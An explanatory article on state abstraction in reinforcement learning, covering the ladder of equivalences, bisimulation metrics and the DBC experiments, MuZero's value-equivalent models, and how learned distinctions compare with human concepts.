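# Which distinctions a limited learner keeps, and whether they match human concepts

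## What it means to keep or drop a distinction

State abstraction means treating several different situations as one. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An animal, a person or a program has limited memory, experience and time to compute, so it cannot respond separately to every difference in its surroundings. It keeps some distinctions and drops others. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated self-driving car. The car must respond to the positions of other cars and the state of the traffic lights, but it can ignore the colour of the buildings and the type of tree along the road, even though its sensors may register them.

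Theories differ on which distinctions a limited learner should keep. In some, the learner drops distinctions that don't affect how much reward it can collect. In others, it keeps those that help it predict the next observation. In rate-distortion theory, it keeps the distinctions that minimize loss for a fixed amount of memory. In work on natural latents, the relevant variables are those an observer could recover from different parts of the same system. People distinguish cups from bowls and threats from favours without using any of these theories. How closely human distinctions match the theoretical ones, or those inside trained machines, is an open and largely empirical question.

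### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states; a set of actions; a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s; a reward function R(s, a), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

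A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the chance of each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the total discounted reward expected from there on. A reward now counts in full, a reward one step later counts γ times its size, a reward two steps later γ² times, and so on. The action value, Q(s, a), is the total expected from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state at once, and its values satisfy an equation that ties each state to its successors:

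V(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of [ R(s, a) + γ × the expected V(s′) ]

Where no policy is named, "value" and "action value" below mean those of an optimal policy.

A delivery robot is in a straight corridor with a desk at the far end. It can drive forward, wait, or turn aside into the wall, which leaves it where it was. Reaching the desk earns a reward of 10 and ends the run. Every other move earns nothing, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. One step from the desk, driving forward is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, because waiting delays the reward by a step. Two steps from the desk, driving forward is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and waiting is worth 8.1.

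### Abstraction as a partition

An abstraction partitions the states into groups, with each state in exactly one group. It keeps the distinction between two states if it puts them in different groups and drops the distinction if it puts them in the same group.

*Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) illustrates two extreme partitions with a small world of five states. One gives every state its own group, so nothing the learner finds out about a familiar state carries over to a new one. The other puts all the states in one group, which lets the learner generalise instantly, but the generalisations are mostly wrong. Every useful partition lies between these extremes. There are 52 ways to partition five states and 115,975 ways to partition ten.

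*When Do Differences Matter* describes the same trade-off from the learner's side. Telling every state apart makes learning intractable in all but very small worlds, but an agent cannot learn a task if it groups together states that require different behaviour. Konidaris (2019) argues that the difficulty grows with the variety of problems an agent must solve. Solving many kinds of problem requires rich senses and a wide range of movements, yet many of those problems become feasible only in a simplified form made for the problem at hand.

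### The ladder of equivalences

By the early 2000s researchers had proposed a good many rules for deciding which states to merge. Li, Walsh and Littman put them in order in 2006, in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, by asking what two states must have in common before an abstraction may merge them. Four of their conditions form a ladder from fine to coarse:

1. **Same rewards and transitions.** Every action earns the same reward in both states and has the same chance of leading to each group. This is bisimulation, and it preserves a complete one-step model of the world at the level of groups.
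2. **Same action values.** Every action, good or bad, is worth the same in both states. The abstraction preserves the long-run worth of each choice and may lose track of when the rewards arrive.
3. **Same best action and value.** The best action is the same in both states and is worth the same. What the inferior actions are worth may differ.
4. **Same best action.** Only the choice itself survives.

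Abel (2020) explains in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that an abstraction that satisfies one condition also satisfies every coarser one. If two states earn the same rewards and lead to the same groups of states with the same probabilities, their action values must agree. If all their action values agree, so do the largest of those values and the action that attains it. A coarser condition drops the value and requires only that the action agree.

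These conditions permit merging states but don't require it, since a partition that puts every state in its own group satisfies all four. So when we call a distinction "dropped" on a rung, we mean that the coarsest partition allowed on that rung does not include it.

Four pairs of situations from the robot's building show where the rungs part company.

Two squares lie the same distance from the desk, one with red walls and one with blue. Wall colour changes neither the rewards nor where the robot ends up, so every rung drops the distinction.

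The building has two drop boxes. At the first, any action gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. At the second, any action gives no reward and leads to a state where any action gives a reward of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, that later reward is worth exactly 1 at the second box, so every action has the same value at both boxes. Their immediate rewards differ, and only the finest rung separates them.

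Two squares are both one step from the desk, but one is beside a plain wall and the other is beside a glass door. Turning aside into the door gives a reward of −5, so the action value of turning aside is 9 beside the wall and −5 + 9 = 4 beside the door. Driving forward is the best action on both squares, with a value of 10. The two finer rungs keep the distinction between the squares, and the two coarser ones drop it.

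*Distance.* Being one step from the desk is worth 10, and being two steps away is worth 9. The best action in both cases is to drive forward, so only the coarsest rung merges the two distances.

| Pair of states | Same rewards and transitions | Same action values | Same best action and value | Same best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red walls, blue walls | merged | merged | merged | merged |
| Early payment, late payment | separate | merged | merged | merged |
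| Plain wall, glass door | separate | separate | merged | merged |
| One step away, two steps away | separate | separate | separate | merged |

Whether colour is relevant depends on what the abstraction must preserve. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes a grid world whose states record a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that rises with the current colour, and another advances the counter for a fixed penalty. Neither moves the agent. The same-action-values rung kept the colour and both coordinates, because the value of the colour-changing action depends on the colour, even though the action is useless. The rung that requires the same best action and value kept only the two coordinates. The same-best-action rung kept only the horizontal coordinate, and a planner using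 that abstraction ended up with a suboptimal policy.

That failure is typical of the coarsest rung. According to Walsh and colleagues' summary of the theory, a planner that solves the merged problem on any of the three finer rungs has also solved the original one. But Q-learning, a standard algorithm that corrects its estimates of action values after each step, is only sure to converge on the two finest. On the next rung, which merges states with the same best action and value, its estimates may never settle if its behaviour keeps changing, although choosing the action with the highest estimate is still optimal. On the coarsest rung, it can settle on a bad policy.

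Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, show that merging states can prevent a learner from finding the best policy even when the merged states can still represent it. Their example has only four states and no discounting. From either of two starting states, one action pays 0 and leads to a state where the agent can collect 3. The other pays 1 and leads to a state where it can collect at most 1. The first action is therefore better, with a total of 3 rather than 2. But the two later states share a best action, so the coarsest level of abstraction merges them. Both starting actions then appear to lead to the same place, and the learner chooses the second because it pays 1 more immediately.

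Exact equality is rare outside toy problems, so theorists also allow states in a group to differ slightly. If no action value differs by more than ε within a group, the best policy over the groups loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) takes this bound from earlier work by Abel and others. The bound is loose. When γ, the discount factor, is 0.9, the bound is 200ε. The squares one and two steps from the robot's desk differ by at most 1 in any action value, so the bound allows a loss of 200 in a problem where only 10 is at stake. Merging them actually loses nothing, because the robot drives forward from both.

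### Whose policy?

Li, Walsh and Littman also had a fifth condition, equal action values under every policy, which they placed just below the finest rung. But equal rewards and transitions guarantee equal values only for policies that ignore the dropped detail. Suppose a robot's policy is to drive forward beside blue walls and wait forever beside red ones. One step from the desk, its position is worth 10 if the walls are blue and 0 if they are red, although rewards and transitions are identical. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) adds the same kind of condition for one of the bisimulation metrics, which are graded versions of the finest rung. The metric tied to a particular policy is provably unaffected by irrelevant noise when the policy does not react to it.

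Which distinctions matter therefore depends on the policies that the abstraction has to serve. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) aims for an abstraction that suffices for one particular agent, a program in which a fixed large language model picks the actions. An abstraction meant for tasks not yet known has to keep any distinction that might matter. When Walsh and colleagues' method transfers abstractions from old tasks to new ones, it keeps a variable if even one of the old tasks needed it.

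### Histories

So far the robot has had access to its exact position, but a real robot sees through a camera, and two corridors can look alike. In a partially observable process, the agent's observations reveal only part of the state, so situations that look the same may require different actions. For example, a robot at a fork in the corridor may have passed a sign, now out of sight, that named the right desk. The correct action then depends on the robot's history, the record of its past observations and actions. Echchahed and Castro note that programs that play Atari video games often use only the last few frames, stacked together. Recurrent neural networks carry forward a running summary of the history.

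An abstraction can partition histories just as it partitions states. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extends the ladder to histories and adds a more demanding condition above it, that the summary must predict both the reward and the next observation. A summary that meets this condition can also predict its own next group, which is the finest rung, and therefore preserves the optimal action values. These implications do not hold in reverse. For example, all four rungs drop wall colour, but a robot that has to predict its next camera image must keep it, even though it is useless for deliveries. Predictive states, which are summaries that keep exactly what is needed to predict future observations, belong to this more demanding family.

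Ni and colleagues also explain why the definition of the finest level includes reward. A summary that puts every history into a single group predicts its own next group perfectly, because there is only one. Another requirement, such as predicting the reward, is needed to rule out this trivial solution.

### Measuring what a learner has kept

Partitions in large systems are too big to list, so researchers measure information instead. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of n equally likely states takes log₂ n bits, so picking out one of eight takes three bits.

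The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

Suppose the robot's corridor has four squares and each may have red or blue walls, with all eight combinations of square and colour equally likely. A partition by square carries two bits about the state and none about the colour. If the two squares nearest the desk are instead always red and the other two always blue, the same partition carries one bit about colour, even though the robot's task hasn't changed. A learner can therefore hold information about a feature only because that feature is correlated with something it needs.

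Researchers usually test whether a feature can be read from a neural network's internal activations by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on those activations. This test does not show whether the network uses the feature.

### Ideal, trained and human distinctions

Three questions are easy to confuse here: what an optimal learner should keep given its limits, what trained learners actually keep, and whether either set of distinctions matches the ones people draw.

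The question about the optimal learner has a mathematical answer once someone has fixed the reward, the discount, the range of tasks and the limit. The answer can vary between situations within one task. Jong and Stone used a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and take them to one of four destinations. The destination has no effect on the best move until the passenger is aboard, but almost every move depends on it after that. The answer can also change with the task. The robot could safely ignore the glass door when its way to the desk was clear, but it may hit the door if a trolley blocks that way.

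Theory does not reliably predict which distinctions a trained learner keeps, so experiments are needed to find out. Ni and colleagues sorted about twenty training methods by the abstraction that each would reach at its optimum. Training on action values alone would reach the same-action-values rung, and adding a loss for predicting the next internal state would reach the finest rung. They could not identify a rung for the game-playing program MuZero, whose value-equivalent model only has to get the value updates right. But training can stop short of the optimum. In Jong and Stone's four-state world, two actions in one state are both worth exactly 3. After a run of Q-learning that had already found an optimal policy, the estimates were 3.00 and 2.60. Someone relying on those estimates would wrongly conclude that the learner needed a distinction it could do without. Jong and Stone had to combine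 25 runs in a statistical test to avoid this error.

A learner can also err by keeping a useless distinction. Reward alone doesn't penalize this, so a network with spare capacity may keep representing wall colour indefinitely without earning less reward. High reward is therefore poor evidence that a learner has dropped the distinctions that are unnecessary in theory. Luo and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier research on bisimulation metrics, which mostly reported the agents' reward and seldom checked the learned distances themselves.

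Comparing either kind of answer with human concepts requires expressing those concepts in the same terms. Raman and colleagues treat a concept as a yes-or-no function of the state, for instance whether the paddle in a video game is past the middle of the screen. A set of such concepts defines an abstraction by grouping states that have the same answer for every concept. They call a concept decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions. Their smallest example has four numbered states in a ring, with a reward of 1 in the odd states and 0 in the even ones. People understand both evenness and divisibility by three, but only evenness determines the reward here. An agent that can only tell whether the number is even stays put on odd states and moves off even ones, for an average value of 9.5. An agent that can only tell whether the number is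 divisible by three has to treat states 1, 2 and 4 alike, and gets 9.1.

On larger problems, including several from health care, the selection algorithm recovered the sets of concepts that people had picked by hand, and performed as well or better. This suggests that people can name what matters for a task when the task is in front of them. It is weaker evidence about everyday concepts, because the algorithm could only choose from a list of human concepts.

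Everyday concepts must be measured separately. Researchers ask people what they call a thing, whether it belongs to a category, how similar two things are, or which features a thing has. In specialised fields such as chess, experts label examples. These methods may give different results. *Avoiding Conflict* cites arguments that words do not capture the richness of the concepts behind them, and evidence that brain damage can impair one kind of competence with words while leaving another intact.

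People also differ in what they mean by the same word. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for words from two domains, then used statistical clustering to estimate how many versions of each concept exist in the population. They found at least ten to thirty, even for common nouns. Participants tended to believe, wrongly, that other people shared their meanings. A mismatch between a machine's categories and the average person's is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two people would differ on the same test.

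## Robot control from video with distracting backgrounds

A program can learn to control a simulated robot from camera images alone, and researchers can make the task harder by playing unrelated video behind the robot. Two frames may then show the same posture in front of different scenes. Under bisimulation, the finest rung of the ladder, the learner should treat these frames as one situation because the background changes neither the rewards nor the robot's movements. It should keep only differences such as posture and speed. To train a network to do this, researchers first had to turn bisimulation's all-or-nothing equivalence into a distance.

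### From equivalence to distance

Bisimulation began as a way to compare concurrent computer processes. Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to MDPs in 2003 and showed how to find the coarsest partition. Their algorithm starts with every state in one group and separates states with different rewards. It then splits any group whose members have different chances of reaching some group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting.

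The resulting partition is sensitive to small numerical differences, as Ferns, Panangaden and Precup point out in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), first presented in 2004. In their example, only one state gives a reward, and two other states lead to it with slightly different probabilities. If the reward is tiny and the probabilities are almost equal, those two states are interchangeable in practice, but the partition still separates them. Transition probabilities usually come from measurements, so such small differences are normal and the partition would merge very few states.

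Their remedy was the bisimulation metric, a distance d between states that is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar:

d(s, t) = the largest, over all actions a, of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ × W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

The first term is the gap in immediate reward. The second is the discounted gap between the places the action leads to. (Ferns and colleagues also multiply the two terms by adjustable weights. The plain form here follows later papers.)

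W is the transport distance, the smallest total needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other by moving probability between states, where each unit of probability moved from state u to state v adds d(u, v) to the total. Suppose an action leads from s to state X with probability 0.7 and to state Y with probability 0.3, and from t to each with probability 0.5. If X and Y are 10 apart, the smallest total comes from moving 0.2 of the probability from X to Y, which gives a distance of 0.2 × 10 = 2.

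A cruder measure, total variation, ignores how far apart X and Y are. On a five-by-five grid, Ferns and colleagues computed a version of the metric based on total variation 100 to 10,000 times faster. But at high discount factors, as they loosened the tolerance, that version went abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything.

The formula defines d in terms of itself. To solve it, one can set all distances to zero, apply the formula to every pair of states, and repeat with the new distances. This converges because each round shrinks the error. Suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most e on any pair. The estimates enter the formula only as shipping costs, so the cost of the cheapest plan also differs by at most e. The formula multiplies that cost by γ, so the new estimates differ by at most γe. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round leaves at most nine-tenths of the error, and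 22 rounds reduce it at least tenfold.

The metric is useful because the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. The proof is by induction on the rounds of computing values and distances together. Both start at zero, where the claim holds. Suppose it holds after some number of rounds. In the next round, the values of s and t differ by at most the largest difference that any single action makes. For each action, that difference is at most the reward gap plus γ times the gap in expected next value. To bound the gap in expected next value, we use the plan that turns one next-state distribution into the other by moving probability the least total distance. Moving a unit of probability from u to v changes the expected value by at most d(u, v), so the total change is at most the total distance moved. The claim therefore holds after the next round, and in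 the limit.

The bound can be exact, as it is for two states that loop back to themselves whatever the agent does, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, their distance satisfies d = 0.2 + 0.9d, so d = 2. Applying the equation repeatedly from d = 0 gives 0.2, 0.38, 0.542 and so on, approaching 2. The states' values are 10 and 8, which also differ by 2.

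The robot's two drop boxes are both worth 1, but the distance between them is 2. The early box gives a reward of 1 immediately, and then the run ends. The late box gives no immediate reward but leads to a state that gives a reward of 1/0.9, so that state is 1/0.9 away from the end of the run. Adding the difference in immediate rewards to the discounted distance between the next states gives 1 + 0.9 × (1/0.9) = 2. A small distance ensures similar values, but values can also be similar when the distance is large.

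### Distances under one policy

The metric takes the largest gap over all actions, so an action that no sensible agent would take can determine the distance between two states. In the squares beside the plain wall and the glass door, turning aside leaves the robot where it was, but the reward is 5 lower beside the door. The distance d between these squares therefore satisfies d = 5 + 0.9d, which gives d = 50, although the most reward the robot can get is 10.

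Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls this pessimism and removes it by fixing a policy π. The new distance compares only the rewards and next states that π produces:

dπ(s, t) = |average reward from s − average reward from t| + γ × W(next states from s, next states from t)

If the policy always drives forward, the wall and door squares are at distance 0. The distance now bounds the gap in value under π instead of the gap in optimal value. The new distance also avoids comparing actions by label. Castro describes two equally valuable states that the original metric places far apart because their best actions have different labels. A driver would probably see a left-hand bend and a right-hand bend as the same kind of situation, but the original metric cannot match steering left in one with steering right in the other.

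A drawback of the policy-dependent metric is that it is guaranteed to ignore irrelevant noise only if the policy does, and Luo and colleagues note that even an optimal policy may not. In the drop-box example, suppose the robot stands at a fork with one box on each side. Both boxes are worth the same, so a policy that picks the early box when the walls are red and the late box when they are blue is optimal. Under that policy, the distance between the red fork and the blue fork is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, although they differ only in colour.

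Castro's version was also a step towards images. The same three authors had extended the original metric to continuous states in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), but it still took a lot of computation. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) estimate in *MICo* that, in practice, the computation for a finite problem grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by about 32. Castro instead trained a neural network to estimate the distance between two states from sampled experience, although the method assumed that each action has only one possible outcome.

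### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained the robot's image encoder itself to respect these distances. An encoder is a network that turns an image, or a short stack of images, into a list of numbers. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control or DBC, draws pairs of moments from the robot's past experience and adjusts the encoder to reduce this loss:

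( ‖z₁ − z₂‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ × W₂(predicted next z from moment 1, predicted next z from moment 2) )²

Here z₁ and z₂ are the encoder's outputs, ‖z₁ − z₂‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards received. A second network predicts the next z as a bell-shaped distribution, so a formula gives the transport distance W₂ between two predictions directly from their means and spreads. Training alternates between the policy, the encoder and the predictor.

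This loss does not require the encoder to preserve enough detail to redraw the image, which is its main difference from two of the baselines. Those two, SLAC and a version of DBC's own architecture, learned by reconstructing what the camera saw, so they had to represent the background. A third baseline learned by distinguishing true future observations from false ones. The fourth, DeepMDP, learned to predict rewards and its own next representation.

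The experiments used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite, whose tasks include spinning an object with a finger, running like a cheetah and walking on two legs. With the standard plain background, SLAC generally did best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, the other methods began to do worse but DBC did not. With natural video in the background, DBC did substantially better than the other methods. A policy trained with the circles in the background also worked with video that was not in its training data.

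In a separate test the program drove a car along a simulated motorway with 20 other vehicles, using five roof cameras. The baselines here included soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard control algorithm without any special training for its representation. After 100,000 training steps, Zhang and colleagues averaged these results over 100 drives:

| Measure | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
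| Distance driven | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

Over only three training runs, DBC drove farthest and finished with a total reward 46.8% higher than the next best method's. However, it crashed harder than DeepMDP.

### What the encoder dropped

Zhang and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps that place similar encoder representations near each other. Frames with similar robot postures were neighbours even when their backgrounds looked very different, whereas an autoencoder trained to reconstruct images put the same pairs far apart. On the motorway, the encoder grouped frames with different clouds and sun positions. It also grouped frames in which the car had flipped onto its side, whatever the colour of the surrounding walls. These maps show that the encoder gave the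 background little weight, but not that it discarded the background completely, since a linear probe may still be able to separate two neighbouring points.

The experiment had no human participants, but a person at the controls would presumably disregard the clouds and the video too. It is less clear that a person would group obstacles as the learner did. One cluster contained frames with something on the car's right, and the paper describes the difference between a dark wall, a bright car and a truck as irrelevant. A person might steer the same way in all three cases and still keep the distinction between a wall and a vehicle, because vehicles have people in them.

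The reward gives the learner little incentive to distinguish other obstacles from walls. It adds one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.0001 points per newton-second of impact. An impact of 1,000 newton-seconds, enough to change the speed of a one-tonne car by a metre per second, therefore loses only as many points as the car gains from ten centimetres of progress. A crash may also prevent later progress, but so may a crash into a wall.

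People also differ from the encoder in what they keep for later tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal bisimulation representation contains all the causes of the reward, so it should serve any new task whose reward depends on some of the same causes. They froze an encoder trained on walking and used it to train successful policies for standing and running. By the same reasoning, they expect a walking encoder to fail at picking up objects, because objects had no effect on the walking reward. A person may ignore a cup while walking across a room and still be able to pick it up when asked.

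### A larger test

DBC's advantage did not hold up well. Luo and colleagues compared seven methods on 20 control tasks with noisy numerical readings and 14 with images, and DBC consistently came last. Plain SAC and DeepMDP, neither of which learns a metric, performed reasonably well. RAP, which also uses a metric, led on most of the image tasks, so the result does not count against all metric-based methods.

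The test itself may be part of the explanation. Earlier work on these metrics, including DBC, used greyscale video. Luo and colleagues found that greyscale video was not much harder than a plain background when training and testing used the same videos. The hardest setting was random noise that changed every background pixel at each step.

They also measured the filtering directly, with a score they call the denoising factor. It compares the average distance between frames that show the same robot state against different backgrounds with the average distance between random frames. If these distances are 1 and 3, the factor is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A perfect encoder scores 1, and one that separates both kinds of pair equally scores 0.

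To find out what the metric contributed, Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone while an ordinary SAC agent collected experience. The encoder filtered out some of the noise, but less than one trained to predict its own next representation. Layer normalisation, a routine step that rescales the numbers inside a network, often mattered more. On one task with noisy readings, it raised DeepMDP's score from 348 to 776 out of 1,000, and DBC's from 24 to 343.

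These findings weaken the case for learning distances between states more than the case for bisimulation. DeepMDP predicts the reward and its own next representation, and these predictions match the two conditions that define bisimulation, the finest rung. A learner can apparently get close to that abstraction by making these predictions, without estimating how far apart two states are.

Other researchers kept the distances and made them easier to estimate. Instead of finding the pairing of next states that minimizes their average distance, the MICo distance draws one next state from each side independently and averages the distance between them. This saves computation and works with any transition probabilities. Castro and colleagues found that adding it to training improved a range of Atari-playing agents, as well as both SAC and DBC on the control suite. But it can put a state at a positive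 distance from itself. Suppose a state gives no reward and leads with equal probability to X or Y, which are 10 apart and each at distance 0 from itself. Two independent draws differ half the time, so their average distance is 5, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the state is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from itself. For the same reason, frames that differ only in background can stay a positive distance apart instead of merging exactly.

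That flaw matters less for some purposes. In *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*, Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2025) used independent draws to shape representations for estimating a policy's value from a fixed set of old data. This calculation can diverge when the representation is poor, but they proved that their representations keep one standard algorithm from diverging. In experiments against seven alternatives, the method improved stability and accuracy on 10 of 13 datasets.

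### When rewards are rare

A policy-dependent distance is at most the largest difference in reward divided by 1 − γ, which is ten times that difference when the discount factor γ is 0.9. If a robot has never found the desk, every reward in its records is zero, so every distance is zero and the loss pulls all its camera images towards a single point. Zero distances are correct for a policy that never receives a reward, because every position then has a value of zero. But a robot that cannot tell its positions apart will have trouble finding a better policy.

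Representations can also fail in the opposite way, by growing without limit. Echchahed and Castro describe fixes for both failures, which Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proposed in 2021. A cap on the size of the representation prevents unlimited growth. To counter collapse, they added an internally generated reward and a second training task, in which the learner predicts the robot's action from the representations before and after it. The encoder therefore has to keep information about the robot's movements even when the main task gives no reward. It can still drop the unrelated video, which doesn't help with the prediction, but it now keeps some distinctions that bisimulation would merge.

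### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, identified another way the policy-dependent metric can merge too much. In their example, the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in each of two states. One action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, but the rewarded action differs between the states. The average reward is ½ in both, so the metric gives the states a distance of 0. An agent that represents them identically cannot follow the policy, because it cannot tell which rewarded action to use.

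The revised metric averages the reward gaps between independently drawn actions instead of comparing average rewards. In the example, the two draws give different rewards half the time, so the reward gap rises from 0 to ½. However, two independent draws from the first state also differ half the time, so that state has a reward gap of ½ from itself. The revised metric separates more situations, but some of the separation reflects randomness in the policy.

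The second change is to adjust the balance between immediate rewards and later states during training, using a weight c on later states. Earlier methods fixed this balance in advance. The weight rose from its starting value of 0.5 in all nine control tasks with MICo's distance measure, but rose in some and fell in others with SimSR's, which is based on the angle between representations. The weighted value bound of Ferns and colleagues requires c to be at least the discount factor, so when c falls below 0.5, that particular guarantee no longer holds for any discount factor above 0.5.

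Performance improved considerably all the same. The researchers added each metric to DrQ-v2, an established algorithm for control from images. The first column below gives DrQ-v2's scores without any metric:

| Task | DrQ-v2 alone | MICo | Revised MICo | SimSR | Revised SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 691 | 483 | 791 | 767 | 848 |
| Reacher, hard | 572 | 307 | 963 | 95 | 857 |
| Quadruped walk | 680 | 249 | 652 | 575 | 786 |
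| Hopper hop | 189 | 227 | 274 | 79 | 230 |

Each of the original metrics made DrQ-v2 worse on seven of the nine tasks. Revised MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks, and revised SimSR beat it on all nine. Each score for the metrics is an average of only three runs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the suite's default backgrounds for this comparison, so the gains are not evidence that the revised metrics filter out distracting video better.

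In February 2026, Liang, Liu and colleagues returned to the problem of rare rewards with *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*. Their method, TEB, computes the distance between states from random draws from a learned prediction instead of the actual rewards. The predictor estimates the discounted sum of the next several rewards, and the spread of its predictions is not allowed to fall below a set minimum. Two draws will therefore almost always differ, even where every actual reward is zero, and they prove that the expected distances cannot all shrink to zero.

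This prevents collapse, but random spread alone cannot show which situations differ, since two draws for the same situation also differ. Any useful structure has to come from the predicted averages and the predictions of the next state. Predicted rewards produced better policies than actual rewards on most of the three robot-arm tasks tested.

TEB also uses the distance to encourage exploration. It measures how far each situation lies from an average of recent experience and gives a bonus equal to γ times the new distance, minus the old distance. Over a long run these bonuses cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting situation, so they do not change which policy is best. The proof assumes the distance is fixed, but in practice it changes throughout training.

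TEB outperformed the other methods on six robot-arm tasks with rare rewards and visual distractions, with best success rates of 87.9% at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% at pushing one back. It also covered the most ground in all seven mazes, which had no rewards. It covered 87% of one square maze, compared with 71% for CeSD, the strongest earlier method overall, but only 47% compared with 46% in another with a bottleneck. The maze agents received their coordinates directly, so Liang and colleagues did not train an encoder there, and the maze results test only the exploration bonus. The robot-arm agents did have to learn from images, but we can't tell from their success rates whether their encoders merged frames that differed only in the background.

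## MuZero and models that need only predict value

The encoders in the robot-control experiments determine which distinctions a learner keeps about its present situation. A learner that plans must also represent possible future situations, and it can drop distinctions there too. A delivery robot considering driving forward twice could predict its next two camera images in full, including the wall colour. Or it could predict only the reward it would collect and how good its position would be afterwards.

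MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, plans without predicting any images. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as the successor to AlphaZero, which had mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero looked ahead with a simulator that contained the rules, whereas MuZero has to learn a substitute for them. Its training does not require that substitute to resemble the real game.

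### How MuZero plans and learns

MuZero consists of three neural networks:

1. The encoder turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. For Atari games it receives the last 32 frames and actions, and for Go the last eight board positions.
2. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The program can feed that hidden state back in with another action, so it can look many steps ahead without a new observation.
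3. The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy. This predicted policy is known as the policy prior.

Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures, starting from the encoded present. It walks down the tree many times, and at each point it picks the action a with the highest score:

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after that action, P(a) is its probability under the policy prior, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is a weight that changes very slowly. An untried action with a prior probability of 0.6 therefore gets six times the bonus of one with a prior probability of 0.1. When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, the dynamics network adds one new hidden state, the prediction network estimates its value, and the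 program updates the averages along the path. After 800 such walks in board games, or 50 in Atari games, the program chooses a real move according to how often the search tried each one.

For training, the program takes a recorded stretch of play, encodes the starting point and runs the dynamics network forward for five steps with the actions it actually played. The loss adds up three errors over these steps:

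loss = reward errors + value errors + policy errors

The loss also includes a small penalty on large network weights. The target for the reward is the reward the program received. The target for the value is the final result in board games, and in Atari games it is the rewards from the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The target for the policy is the share of visits that the search gave each action. No term in the loss compares a hidden state with the next observation, or even with the encoder's output for that observation.

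Two observations can therefore share a hidden state if they require the same predictions after every sequence of actions in the training data. The robot's model could discard wall colour, provided the robot's policy didn't depend on it. The model would have to distinguish between the two drop boxes, even though they have the same value, because the reward for one comes a step later and so the reward predictions differ.

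MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median human-normalised score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier method.

### Value equivalence

A model can be wrong about the next state and still be good enough for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. Many planning methods repeat a step called a value update. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the update computes a new number for every state s:

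new number for s = the expected value, under π, of [ reward + γ × v(next state) ]

Repeating the update from any starting function converges to the value of π. A model supplies the rewards and next states for this calculation. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal chance, but a model with correct rewards always predicts state C. If a function assigns 0, 2 and 1 to A, B and C, the real average and the model's prediction are both 1, so the model passes. If another function assigns 1 to both A and B and 0 to C, the real average is 1 but the model's prediction is 0, so the model fails.

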